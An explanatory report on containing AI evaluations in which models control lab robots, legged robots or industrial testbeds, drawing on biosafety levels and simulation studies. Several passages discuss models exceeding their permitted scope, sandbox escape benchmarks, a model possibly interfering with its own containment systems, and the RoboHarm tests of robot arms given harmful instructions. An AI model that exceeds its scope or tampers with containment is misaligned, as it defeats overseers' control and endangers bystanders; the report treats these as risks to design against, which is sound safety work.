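# Containment requirements for AI evaluations that give models control of physical equipment

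## What changes when an evaluated model can move physical equipment

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Most evaluations happen entirely in software. The model answers questions, writes code or works its way through a practice network, and someone grades the result. Others give the model control of physical equipment, such as a laboratory robot that moves liquids, a walking robot or the pumps of a miniature water plant. Containment is the set of measures that keep a test's effects within limits the evaluator chose beforehand. Software evaluators have tools and published guidance for this, but those who work with physical equipment mostly borrow from laboratory safety and industrial engineering and work out the rest themselves.

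*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) dates the first case of an AI system directly controlling laboratory equipment to 1990, in work by Jan Żytkow and colleagues. A general-purpose model can now operate a machine it was not trained on, through the same kind of interface it uses to search the web or run code.

### The path of a command

The models under test usually work as agents. The International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), an account of joint testing by government AI institutes, defines an agent by its ability to plan, use tools and complete tasks. In practice, an agent is a model running in a loop. It produces text, some of which is a tool call, which specifies a function and the settings to use. The software around the model, called the harness, passes the tool call to another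 system and returns the result as text, which the model processes before producing the next call. Many harnesses carry out tool calls in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the model can reach. An actuator is a device that turns a command into a physical effect, such as a pump, valve, heater, motor or robot arm.

Suppose the next step in an experiment is to start a pump. The model writes a tool call with the pump's name and a flow rate. The harness forwards the call to a program on the laboratory's own computer, often over the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. That program calls the pump's driver. Anthropic describes a driver as software that translates between a computer's operating system and a device, using simple commands such as "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature). In August 2026, it previewed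 the Model Hardware Standard, a common driver format for laboratory and factory devices. The pump's driver turns the flow rate into a signal that the pump's controller accepts, the controller powers the motor, and liquid moves. A sensor reading then returns through the same chain to the model as text.

One instruction from a model can lead to many physical actions. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents control physics instruments by writing code into a notebook they share with the human experimenter. In one example, on a virtual instrument, a few lines of code sweep a magnet from −9 to 9 tesla in 200 steps. In the mode meant for supervised work, the experimenter must approve the code in a dialog box before it runs. The approval covers the code as a whole, so one click would authorise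 all 200 settings of a strong magnetic field.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. The framework's documentation, UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, adds that a tool's own code also runs outside, and only the work that the tool explicitly hands over runs inside. A custom tool that communicates directly with a pump driver would therefore run in the main evaluation process, and cutting the sandbox off from the network would not affect it. An evaluator can route the call through the sandbox instead, but that contains only the software, and the pump would still move liquid outside the sandbox.

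### Cloud labs, robots and industrial testbeds

A cloud lab is an automated laboratory whose customers order experiments remotely through software. Robots carry out the work and send back data, as in the protein experiments that OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports. When software also chooses each new experiment from the results of the last, the lab is called a self-driving laboratory. Evaluators in this setting want to know whether a model's plans work with real reagents and machines. Written tests are a poor guide to this. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study in *Nature Communications* in which scores on subject-matter questions did not reliably translate into laboratory competence. Competence also varies by task. On 37 virtual-instrument tasks, Cai and colleagues' agents met 70 to 83 percent of the criteria for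 taking measurements but only 28 to 46 percent of those for analysing them. Evaluators also need to know whether a model that is good at laboratory work would help someone do dangerous work. OpenAI notes that its own results may have implications for biosecurity.

Robot evaluations usually measure how well a model turns what its cameras show into movement. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave a dozen models control of simulated robots and tried several on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. Performance depended heavily on how the model was connected to the robot. When models moved a simulated arm directly, they completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. On a subset of ten tasks, one model's success rate rose from 6 to 32 percent with a small aid that let it point at a spot and get its distance. A score therefore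 describes a model combined with a particular body, controller and set of tools, and an evaluator who changes any of them has a new system to assess. *Physical AI* (2026) likewise treats the complete physical agent as the unit of evaluation, while keeping tests of single components as a useful part of the process.

The third setting is industrial control, where computers and controllers known as operational technology run physical processes such as water treatment or power generation. Testing an agent on a working plant would put the plant's customers at risk, so evaluators use a testbed, a purpose-built physical or simulated copy, such as a small water treatment line with real pumps and tanks. They may want to find out whether an agent that gets into the network could disturb the process, or whether an agent employed to run the process would keep it within safe limits. Large research facilities,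 some of which run their instruments on EPICS (the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System), offer useful advice on the second question. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends treating an agent that controls an instrument as a "fallible operator" and never as the safety system.

### Why a physical run is harder to contain

A software test starts afresh each time. Inspect gives every test item its own sandbox, and deleting the sandbox undoes most of what the model did. Physical instruments keep their state between runs, their readings drift, and a wrong command can damage the sample or the hardware. Cai and colleagues give these problems as a reason for building virtual instruments that replay recorded data, which let them run 1,850 trials. *LabShield* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about laboratories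 with fragile glassware and hazardous substances, where a planning error may be irreversible.

Physical runs also consume materials and time. OpenAI's experiments used 580 plates and ran more than 36,000 reactions, and at that scale the price of reagents becomes the limit. Time is also limited because one robot can do only one trial at a time. Berman and colleagues mostly ran 35 to 200 trials per setting in simulation, but they ran so few on the real Go2 that they present the results as vignettes. The tests closest to the real hazard therefore tend to have the smallest samples, and a few uneventful runs are weak evidence that a rare accident will not happen.

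Moving equipment can also injure people nearby. The Go2 walked around an office, and in one run the model recognised a small bin, judged it to be out of the way, walked the robot into it and dragged the bin for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the machine. A similar collision could injure a visitor's ankle, and no sandbox setting would prevent it.

Speed may be the hardest of these differences to manage. In the same tests, a model's turn took roughly 2 to 8 seconds with text alone and often 15 to 60 seconds with extended reasoning, while the simulated robots' control loops ran at 10 to 125 cycles a second. The fastest loop completes 1,875 cycles during a 15-second turn. Developers handle this gap by leaving fast control to ordinary code or a pretrained controller, so the device can keep operating without the model reasoning at every step. A person reading the log lags even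 further behind the device. *Physical AI* points out that detecting a hazard does not ensure a safe response, because the warning has to reach someone or something with the authority to intervene, and the machine then has to stop safely.

### Four sources of harm

The most familiar risk is ordinary error. UK AISI names accidental damage to infrastructure as its main current concern with agents. On the real Go2 robot, Grok 4.1 Fast mistook a reflection in a glass door for the table it was meant to find and sent the robot charging at the glass. The researchers stopped it in time. Such errors can look sensible from the software side. Anthropic reports that when protein samples foamed during tests at the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to guide Claude to recognise that what it took for a software bug was a physical failure. According to the blog elmerdata.ai, the agent retried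 the failed operation, which is normally reasonable but in this case made the physical problem worse.

A misconfigured environment can cause harm even if the model behaves normally. Inspect's automatically generated Docker configuration blocks network access from the sandbox. If an evaluator supplies a custom configuration, perhaps only to raise a memory limit, it replaces that file entirely, and the sandbox gets outbound internet access unless the new file repeats the block. Defaults that are harmless in software can also be wrong for equipment. Inspect may rerun a command that times out, and its documentation tells users to switch this off where the side effects of a failed first attempt could matter. They could matter for a command such as "dispense five millilitres", which may have released liquid before timing out. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), which reviews public accounts of recent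 incidents, concludes that the evaluation environment is part of the threat model.

A model can also exceed its scope, which is the set of targets, actions and networks that the evaluation permits it to use. This differs from an error, which is a permitted action done badly. In software, the standard example is escaping the sandbox, for which UK AISI published a benchmark in March 2026. With equipment, a model could exceed its scope without escaping a sandbox, for example by moving an instrument that was not part of the test with a tool it was allowed to use.

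The last source is a person who misuses the access. In September 2026 the group Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which people gave hazardous instructions to three AI systems controlling real robot arms. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit safety refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from Claude Fable 5.1 on a single task, stabbing a baby doll. The 97% figure in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) is for GPT-6 Astra alone, which attempted the harmful action in 97 of its 100 trials and completed it in 60. The third system, MolmoAct2, completed the action in only six trials, but it cannot refuse in words and often just fumbled the task, so the low count does not show that it is safe. RoboHarm is small, with five scenes and one wording for each, but it shows that an evaluator cannot count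 on refusal to protect the people in the room.

Sorting harms this way matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) distinguishes operational safety from biosecurity. A laboratory could run without spills or collisions and still make dangerous work easier for the person who ordered it.

### What the three isolation axes leave out

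The most developed public scheme for containing agent evaluations is the sandboxing protocol UK AISI released with its toolkit in August 2025. It classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code. Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to or compromising the computer that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls the model's contact with external systems, including the internet.

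As the institute summarises them, none of these axes describes a physical effect. A pump test could be strict on all three, with one approved tool, an intact host and no internet connection, and a legitimate call could still flood the bench. Tooling comes closest, since an evaluator can withhold the pump. But once the model can use the pump, the danger usually lies in a quantity, such as speed, temperature or distance, or in the state of the rest of the machine. The protocol was written for software, so this is more a gap in coverage than a mistake. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* would fill the gap with limits that do not depend on the model's behaviour, placed in the equipment's firmware or control layer wherever possible. Berman and colleagues ask for something similar, a way to grant physical access that lets a system affect only certain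 objects.

### The state of public guidance

Three searches of the web, preprints and news on 6 December 2026 found no standard from an official body written specifically for evaluations that give a model control of physical equipment. These searches were narrow and could have missed a standard that has another name or is still in draft.

Some related work exists. The problem areas in the International Network's joint exercise include leakage of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a section on secure evaluation infrastructure. Failure First's published proposal for testing AI-controlled robots includes an emergency stop built into the hardware, but the proposal has no official standing. Anthropic says it will use the preview of its hardware standard to build safety evaluations with its partners, then release the findings as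 guidance when it makes the standard open source. It has not given a date for that release.

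## Grading the hazard: what laboratory biosafety levels offer

Evaluators have no scale of their own for deciding how strictly to contain a physical run, but biologists have graded laboratory work by hazard for decades. Their four biosafety levels are sets of practices, equipment and building features, each stricter than the one before. Infections among laboratory staff gave them good reason to grade the work. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a 1976 count by Pike of 3,921 infections, of which about 4.4 percent were fatal and more than half occurred in research laboratories.

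The World Health Organization (WHO) published its first laboratory biosafety manual in 1983, and the first US manual followed in 1984. The current US edition, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is an advisory document from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its core principle is "protocol-driven risk assessment", which means assessing the risks of each planned experiment, because no single document could list every combination of risks and precautions.

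### Risk groups and biosafety levels

A biological agent is a bacterium, virus, fungus or parasite that causes disease in people. Biologists sort these agents into four risk groups, with the most dangerous in group 4. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which contains a draft of a new US biosafety policy, lists the factors that decide the group. They include how severe the illness is, how it spreads, how small a dose can infect someone and whether vaccines or treatments exist.

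A risk group describes the microbe, while a biosafety level describes the laboratory and the way people work in it. Both scales run from 1 to 4, so they are easy to confuse. The trade magazine Lab Manager calls the sentence "We work with a Level 3 organism" a category error and usually a sign that someone has skipped the risk assessment.

A microbe's risk group and the biosafety level for work with it can differ because the level also depends on the procedure. Under the draft policy, investigators would assess the material, what people will do with it and any genetic modification. Using needles, creating fine airborne droplets or growing large volumes can each raise the chance of exposure. Work with a group 3 microbe often takes place at level 3, but NIH would allow a lower or higher level after a thorough assessment of the handling and any modification.

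Each level combines working practices with two kinds of barrier. Primary barriers are closest to the material, and the standard example is a biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure for handling samples. Secondary barriers are part of the building, such as self-closing doors and a ventilation system that draws air into the room. If a tube breaks inside the cabinet, the cabinet should contain the droplets, and the room should contain them if the cabinet fails.

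The table shows what each level adds to the one before. It follows the *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) from ABSA International, the biosafety profession's association. Details on access and training at the two lower levels come from Oregon State University's *BSL-1 vs BSL-2 Requirements (BMBL 6th Edition)* (2026).

| Level | Work it suits | Practices it adds | Barriers it adds |
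|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well-understood microbes that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Basic training, hand-washing, no food or drink, care with sharp objects, decontamination of surfaces and infectious waste | Gloves; an ordinary laboratory, which may be open to general building traffic |
| 2 | Microbes that cause human disease and pose a moderate hazard | Restricted access during work, training specific to the microbe with annual updates, an occupational health programme | A biosafety cabinet for any step that may splash or create airborne droplets |
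| 3 | Microbes that may cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | Controlled access, two layers of container for live material leaving the room, checks that decontamination has worked | A cabinet for all live material, protective gowns, respirators where needed, two sets of self-closing doors, inward airflow, annual facility tests |
| 4 | Dangerous microbes that spread through the air and often kill, with no vaccine or treatment, and related ones whose risk of transmission is unknown | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit, daily inspection of containment and life support, decontamination of all waste before it leaves | Air-supplied full-body suits, airlocks, a sealed inner shell, dedicated ventilation that does not recirculate air |

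### Why WHO stopped matching levels to microbes

The fourth edition of WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* no longer automatically matches a microbe's risk group to a laboratory's biosafety level. It defines risk as the probability that a hazard will cause harm combined with the severity of that harm. A sealed tube in a locked freezer may contain a serious hazard, but the risk to staff is small until someone opens it.

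In the assessment, staff gather information, evaluate the risks, plan controls, put them in place, and later review both the risks and the controls. Every laboratory must meet core requirements, which in WHO's contents list include training, facility design, protective equipment, waste management and emergency response. If the assessment shows that these are not enough, the laboratory adds what WHO calls heightened control measures, or maximum containment measures for the most dangerous work. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* notes that the choice of measures depends on the nature of the work as well as on the risk assessment.

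Limited resources were one reason for the change. WHO argues that a flexible combination of measures uses them better than a fixed level for each microbe, and gives COVID-19 as an example. Rapid tests, PCR tests (which detect a virus's genetic material) and growing live virus all involve the same pathogen, but people do them in settings ranging from places with no laboratory to rooms with heightened controls. A single level for the virus would be too strict for the rapid test or too lax for the live culture.

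AI evaluators face a similar choice. The same model poses different risks when it controls a water pump than when it controls a heated chemical reactor, so a grade for the model alone would be misleading. Case-by-case assessment requires more judgement, though, and two laboratories may reach different answers. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* is an attempt to make these assessments more consistent. It uses a Spanish method that assesses the exposure risk of a procedure separately from the microbe.

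### Committees, incident reports and waste

In the United States, an institutional biosafety committee checks the researchers' assessment. Under the current NIH Guidelines, institutions that receive NIH support and work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (laboratory-made DNA or RNA) must register such a committee with NIH. The draft policy would require at least five members, including at least two with no other tie to the institution. Members could not approve projects in which they take part or have a financial interest. Approval would last up to three years, and researchers would need new approval before any change that might affect the original assessment.

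These duties come with NIH funding, so they don't apply to a company that takes no NIH money. NIH only encourages such companies to follow the draft. Some other rules apply to everyone, including the federal regulations on select agents, the microbes and toxins listed as serious threats to health. But a private developer could still test an AI agent on low-risk biological work in its own laboratory without any of the committees NIH requires.

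Incident reporting rules depend on the biosafety level. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, institutions must currently report significant accidents and violations within 30 days. They must report a spill or accident immediately if it clearly exposed someone at level 2 or may have exposed someone at levels 3 and 4. The draft would require a first notice within 24 hours for serious incidents and a full report within 30 days. At the two highest levels, institutions would also have to report equipment failures that might have caused a release, even if the backup systems worked.

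That last rule would suit AI evaluations well. When researchers stopped the Go2 robot on its way into a glass door, nobody was hurt, but others could still learn from the fault this revealed. NIH also proposes a national centre where institutions could report near misses voluntarily and in confidence. NIH could not use those reports for enforcement unless the incident caused an infection or a release into the environment.

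Waste treatment also becomes stricter as the level rises. A level 1 laboratory decontaminates infectious material before disposal. At level 3 an autoclave, which sterilises with pressurised steam, should be available, preferably inside the laboratory. A level 4 laboratory decontaminates all waste before it leaves. WHO puts waste management among the core requirements, so it applies to every laboratory. In an automated run, the agent's choices determine what ends up in the waste container. If the agent changes the recipe partway through, the treatment staff chose for the original recipe may no longer be suitable.

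### US rules that changed in 2025 and 2026

The US manual is still in its sixth edition, but the rules around it are changing. Institutional biosafety committees must now publish the minutes of meetings held on or after 1 June 2025. Their membership lists are now public too, as CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements* explains, so an outsider can look up who approved a project and what they discussed, apart from any redactions.

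On 28 July 2026 the US government issued a policy on the most dangerous biological research. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced it to grant holders. The policy prohibits "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly work that could make a pathogen more harmful, and a category of international research. Projects that may belong to the first category remain paused until NIH explains how it will apply the policy. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will confuse people about which studies the government will fund. The prohibitions don't cover a pump test with salt water, but an evaluator who wanted to use real pathogens would have to check them first.

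The draft biosafety policy of 19 August 2026 would replace the NIH Guidelines and extend beyond recombinant DNA work to disease-causing microbes, toxins and genetically modified cells. A comparison table from NIH (2026) shows that it would loosen some rules and tighten others. It would let a single committee member approve certain low-risk experiments, a practice the current rules forbid. Institutions would no longer have to tell NIH about level 2 incidents that needed only first aid, but they would have to publish all their incident reports, including those on minor incidents.

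Comments closed on 19 October. In June, NIH (2026) planned to publish the final policy in the fall, but a news search in early December found no final version. The new rules would take effect six months after publication, so the existing Guidelines still apply.

### A worked example: cell-free protein production

A technician can make a protein without living cells by breaking open bacteria, keeping the extract that contains their protein-building machinery, and adding DNA that encodes the desired protein. OpenAI's GPT-5 experiments used this method. An evaluator might ask an agent to raise the yield of a harmless fluorescent protein using a ready-made extract from a harmless laboratory strain.

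The draft policy would apply only if the work carried a known or potential risk to human health and also involved at least one of four things:

- naturally occurring microbes that cause human disease
- genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms, other than plants
- toxins, prions or other proteins that make copies of their own misfolded shape
- cells or organisms that contain any of these

The fluorescent protein reaction involves none of them. Adding DNA to an extract is not genetic modification under the draft, because NIH reserves that term for changes to cells, organisms and viruses. The run would therefore be outside the policy. The current Guidelines probably exclude it too, since they exempt nucleic acids that are not in cells or viruses, provided nobody has altered them to enter cells.

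A sensible institution would still assess the run. NIH compares the risks of many proteins to chemical hazards, because these proteins cannot replicate. Biosafety Level 1 practices should be ample for the biology. The remaining risks come from the other reagents, the electrical equipment and the robot's moving parts, which biosafety levels do not cover.

Replacing the harmless DNA with a sequence that encodes a toxin would require a new assessment. The draft would then apply, and the full committee would review the experiment if the toxin is a select agent. If it is not, a single member might review it instead. Putting the original DNA into living bacteria would also require a new assessment, because the experiment would involve genetically modified cells. Making the extract in-house from a modified strain would require one too, since someone would have to grow that strain first.

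The robot could receive the same commands whatever the DNA encodes, moving the same few microlitres from one well to another, so a limit on volume or speed would not catch a change in the DNA. The evaluator also has to decide how freely the agent may choose materials. If the agent can order any DNA sequence, a committee has no fixed material to assess before the run begins.

### How far the analogy holds

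Biosafety and AI containment both rest on the sound idea of matching barriers to the hazard before work begins. Layered barriers also make sense for machines, since an enclosure around a robot arm and a locked door to the room do much the same job as a biosafety cabinet and the laboratory around it. Biosafety's practice of assessing the microbe and the procedure separately may be even more useful, because it discourages people from judging a model safe or dangerous without asking what equipment it controls.

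Biosafety levels are an imperfect guide for AI evaluations because they mostly grade microbes that people already understand, whereas evaluators test a model because they do not know what it can do. But biologists deal with unknowns too. A microbe does not automatically belong in risk group 1 because it is missing from the lists for the higher groups. Under the draft, NIH would have to set the containment for novel biological agents that the US manual does not cover, and the definition of "novel" mentions organisms that people create with the help of AI. If a construct combines DNA from several sources, researchers would start by assuming that each sequence works as it did in its original host. They might also choose a higher containment level until they knew more.

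AI evaluators could also start with strict measures and relax them as evidence comes in, but they would know less at the outset. A biologist can begin with the parent organism's known risks and ask what a modification changes. A model's previous version is a weaker guide, and even the same model can perform very differently with a new tool, as Berman and colleagues found in their robot tests.

A harder problem is that a model may be able to interfere with its own containment. A virus can spread and mutate, but it cannot change the ventilation settings or cancel an autoclave cycle. A model might do either if those systems accept commands from a network it can reach. Biosafety engineers can count a ventilation system as a barrier once it works reliably, but an evaluator also has to make sure that the model cannot control it.

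Biosafety levels also cover only biological hazards. A level 1 laboratory could contain a furnace or a robot arm strong enough to break someone's wrist, and visitors could not tell from the level that either was there.

The numbered levels also make biosafety practice look better supported by evidence than it is. *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, a project with WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health among its partners, describes gaps in the evidence for laboratory precautions and warns that unsound ones can give workers a false sense of security. AI evaluators should be even more cautious about assigning levels, because they have no record comparable to Pike's 3,921 infections to learn from. They have more to gain from adopting biosafety's method, which would mean assessing each planned run, having outsiders check the assessment and recording what goes wrong.

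### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

The best-known attempt to apply this idea to AI is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment released in September 2023 on how the company would manage catastrophic risks from its models. The policy introduced AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels, and required stricter safeguards as a model's abilities grew. Level 1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. Level 2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, and level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed limited autonomy.

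In 2023 Anthropic used one number for both a model and its safeguards, which is rather like using one number for both a microbe's risk group and the laboratory's biosafety level. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) uses a separate term for the safeguards, "AI Safety Level Standards", and defines them as sets of technical and operational measures.

Anthropic has since restructured the policy. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a copy of its February notice for version 3.0, presents the levels as part of the original framework. The policy remains voluntary and keeps the principle that risk governance should be proportional. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026. Because the meaning of the levels has shifted, anyone who cites a level should say which version of the policy it comes from.

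The levels have two drawbacks for physical evaluations. They address catastrophic risks, so a chess program at the bottom of the 2023 scale could still break an opponent's finger if it controlled a robot arm. They also depend on knowing what a model can do, which is learned largely through evaluations, so an evaluator has to choose the containment for a run before seeing the results that would help to grade the model.

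### Grades for self-driving laboratories

Some researchers grade the laboratory instead of the model. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs in chemistry and materials science* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) sorts self-driving laboratories by how much they do without people. At the lowest grade, a person transfers data between the experiment and the software that chooses the next one. In the middle grades, the two communicate directly, at first with some human help and then with none. At the highest grade, a laboratory would set its own research goals, which none had done when the paper was written.

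This scale was designed to compare performance, but a safety reviewer can also use it to judge how many chances a person has to notice a mistake. It does not measure how much harm the mistake could do. A laboratory that mixes food dyes with nobody present may be safer than one that heats flammable solvents under supervision. Safe-SDL, a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, addresses that harm more directly by limiting the commands that reach the machine.

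## Deciding whether a simulation or harmless stand-in is enough

Before choosing barriers for a physical run, an evaluator can ask whether the test needs the real equipment and materials. Software can replace the equipment, and a surrogate material (a harmless substance or organism) can replace a hazardous one that the equipment would handle. Either substitution reduces the danger but also limits what the test can reveal.

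### From written protocols to live equipment

The table lists the arrangements used in published evaluations, from the least realistic to the most.

| Set-up | What it measures | What it misses | Hazard that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written protocol task | Whether the model knows the steps and can plan them | Whether a person or machine could carry out the plan | Dangerous information in the answer |
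| Software simulator | Whether the model's code or movements work in a simplified copy of the task | Physical effects that the programmers left out | Dangerous information, and the usual risks of running a model's code |
| Emulated instrument (software with the same controls as a real instrument) | Whether the model can operate the controls | Whether the instrument's product would work | Designs or settings that someone could take to a real instrument |
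| Digital twin (a software model kept in step with one particular machine) | Whether a command suits the machine's present state | Effects outside the model, and mistakes in its record of the machine | Little while the twin stands alone; the machine's own hazards once commands can pass through to it |
| Real hardware with surrogate material | Whether the agent can cope with real liquids, friction and faults | How the hazardous material would behave | Moving parts, heat, electricity and spills |
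| Full live system | Performance under actual working conditions | Rare failures, unless there are a great many runs | Everything the equipment and materials can do |

Written tests are the safest option, but further evidence suggests that they predict laboratory competence poorly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together modelled work with viruses. Language models already scored well on biology benchmarks, yet 5.2 percent of the novices who had one completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. The difference was not significant. The trial tested people using mid-2025 models, so the result may not hold for a current agent connected to a robot.

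Giving the model software to operate makes a test a little more realistic. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that seven agents could carry out at least the first steps of using specialised biological tools. The test involved no physical work, so the main risk was that the agents might help someone design something harmful.

Evaluators can also start with a simulator and then move to real hardware. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write code for a liquid-handling robot. The models could try their scripts in the manufacturer's simulator, and a program graded the results on criteria such as whether the script ran and used the right volumes. The researchers then tested one model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, on a real robot from the same manufacturer, using a commercial kit for joining harmless pieces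 of DNA. A human assistant photographed the robot's deck, told the model what was in each container, ran its scripts unedited and passed back any error messages.

All three physical runs produced the right DNA, a better rate than in simulation, but the physical task was probably no easier. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model often failed to check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory the assistant returned errors until the script ran. Three runs is also a very small sample, since a system that failed half the time would still succeed in all three one time in eight.

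### RAND's study of benchtop DNA synthesis

In *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide*, published on 3 February 2026, the research organisation RAND combined an emulated instrument with a small physical test. RAND had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google design DNA segments, work with a benchtop synthesizer (a machine that makes short pieces of DNA to order) and write laboratory protocols. It chose these tasks because they might be technical obstacles for someone trying to build a dangerous virus.

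Most of the study took place in software. According to a summary from the University of Virginia, *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), the agents used a simulated interface to a commercial synthesizer and had two targets, a harmless fluorescent protein and a gene segment from influenza A. The only physical work the summary describes used a fluorescent protein design from an agent running OpenAI's o3. Researchers made the DNA and put it into bacteria, which glowed green under ultraviolet light. The agent's written protocol needed only minor changes.

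The fluorescent protein was therefore the surrogate material. It was convenient because success is visible and the protein causes no disease. The study is a better precedent for choosing a material than for supervising a run. Somebody must have made the changes to the protocol, but the summary does not identify who did the bench work, who supervised it or who could have stopped it.

RAND reports that every model designed biologically coherent DNA segments in at least some attempts. The older models repeatedly made a small design error that would have stopped the pieces from joining correctly. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro avoided the error and reliably met all the scoring criteria, including an expert's review. The summary lists o3 among the models that made the error but does not explain how its design worked in the laboratory. Someone may have corrected the design or given the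 agent extra help. All eight models are more than a year old, so their scores are best read as a minimum for current agents.

Refusals complicated the comparison between the two targets. Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.5, o3 and GPT-5 refused every request involving influenza, and o3 and Claude Opus 4 also refused about half the requests for the harmless protein. RAND's researchers warned against treating this as effective protection, since they made no serious attempt to get round the refusals. A harmless target reveals skill that refusals would otherwise hide. It doesn't show whether the model would refuse the dangerous version, but an evaluator can test that with a written request and no synthesizer.

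### How VERID checks a run before it starts

Unlike RAND's simulated synthesizer, which replaced a machine, a digital twin can work alongside the machine and check what an agent is about to do with it. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Google, called VERID. Its twin keeps a record of every item on an automated laboratory bench, including positions, container shapes, liquid levels, lids and the supply of clean pipette tips.

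An agent submits its work in command blocks, which are short programs for one stage of an experiment. Each block then goes through the same process:

1. The controller copies the twin's current state.
2. It runs the block on the copy, skipping over waiting periods.
3. It rejects the block if the simulated run breaks a rule, for example by causing a collision, drawing from an empty well, overfilling a container or combining incompatible chemicals.
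4. If the block passes and the agent sends it to the machine, the controller checks it again against the live state.
5. As the machine works, information from the hardware updates the twin.

In supervised runs, a human operator also had to approve the script that had passed the check. The approval applied only to that script, so an agent could not get one script approved and then run another.

In the clearest example, the agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough of liquid at once. Eight tips span at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulator rejected the move, and the agent changed its plan to use seven. The original command was valid code, and a reviewer would have needed both measurements to see the problem. Delley and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can judge a command's safety from the code alone, because it depends on the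 state of the bench at that moment.

The tests used only water and food colouring, with a preview version of Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the agent. They tested the rules on geometry, volumes and supplies. They could not show whether the chemical rules work, because water and food colouring have no dangerous combination for the rules to reject. Screening for hazardous DNA is planned but not yet in place. Three case studies are also too few to establish how often the system would let an unsafe command through.

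They did reveal effects that the simulator missed. In one case, the agent diluted dyes in eleven steps, each of which should have halved the concentration. Dense dye settled at the bottom of the wells, where the tips were drawing liquid, so each step carried forward 68 to 70 percent of the dye instead of 50. If that error persisted through all eleven steps, the last well would contain about 30 to 40 times the intended concentration. The agent noticed that the measurements were wrong and suspected poor mixing, but a human operator found the cause by watching video from the side of the plate.

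With food colouring, that mistake wastes a plate and some time, but with a toxic reagent it could leave staff handling a far stronger solution than the label indicates. A digital twin can also start from incorrect data. If someone loads the wrong bottle, every later check is based on the wrong contents.

*PRISM* (2026) describes a similar check, in which simulation helps refine protocols written by language models before a robot runs them. Its physical evidence is one successful run of PCR, a routine method for copying DNA. The researchers also produced a more complicated cell-staining protocol, but only in simulation.

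### How well simulated results predict physical ones

Recent robotics studies give the best evidence on the gap between simulation and reality, because several ran the same tasks in both. In *LLM4Robot-Bench*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra control of two robot arms for 16 household tasks, with three simulated and three real trials of each. *RESET* (2026) tested programs that an AI system had improved in simulation, then ran them unchanged on four kinds of robot. *Agentic RSR* (2026) compared three ways for a model to control a robot, across 18 tasks.

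| Test | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues: GPT-6 Astra | 41.7% | 45.8% |
| *RESET*: xTrainer, fixed base | 97% | 91% |
| *RESET*: dual-arm Franka, fixed base | 96% | 95% |
| *RESET*: ARX LIFT2, fixed base | 80% | 76% |
| *RESET*: Unitree G1, a humanoid | 84% | 33% |
| *Agentic RSR*: the method it introduces | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| *Agentic RSR*: Code as Policies | 50.0% | 25.6% |
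| *Agentic RSR*: Instruct2Act | 38.9% | 27.8% |

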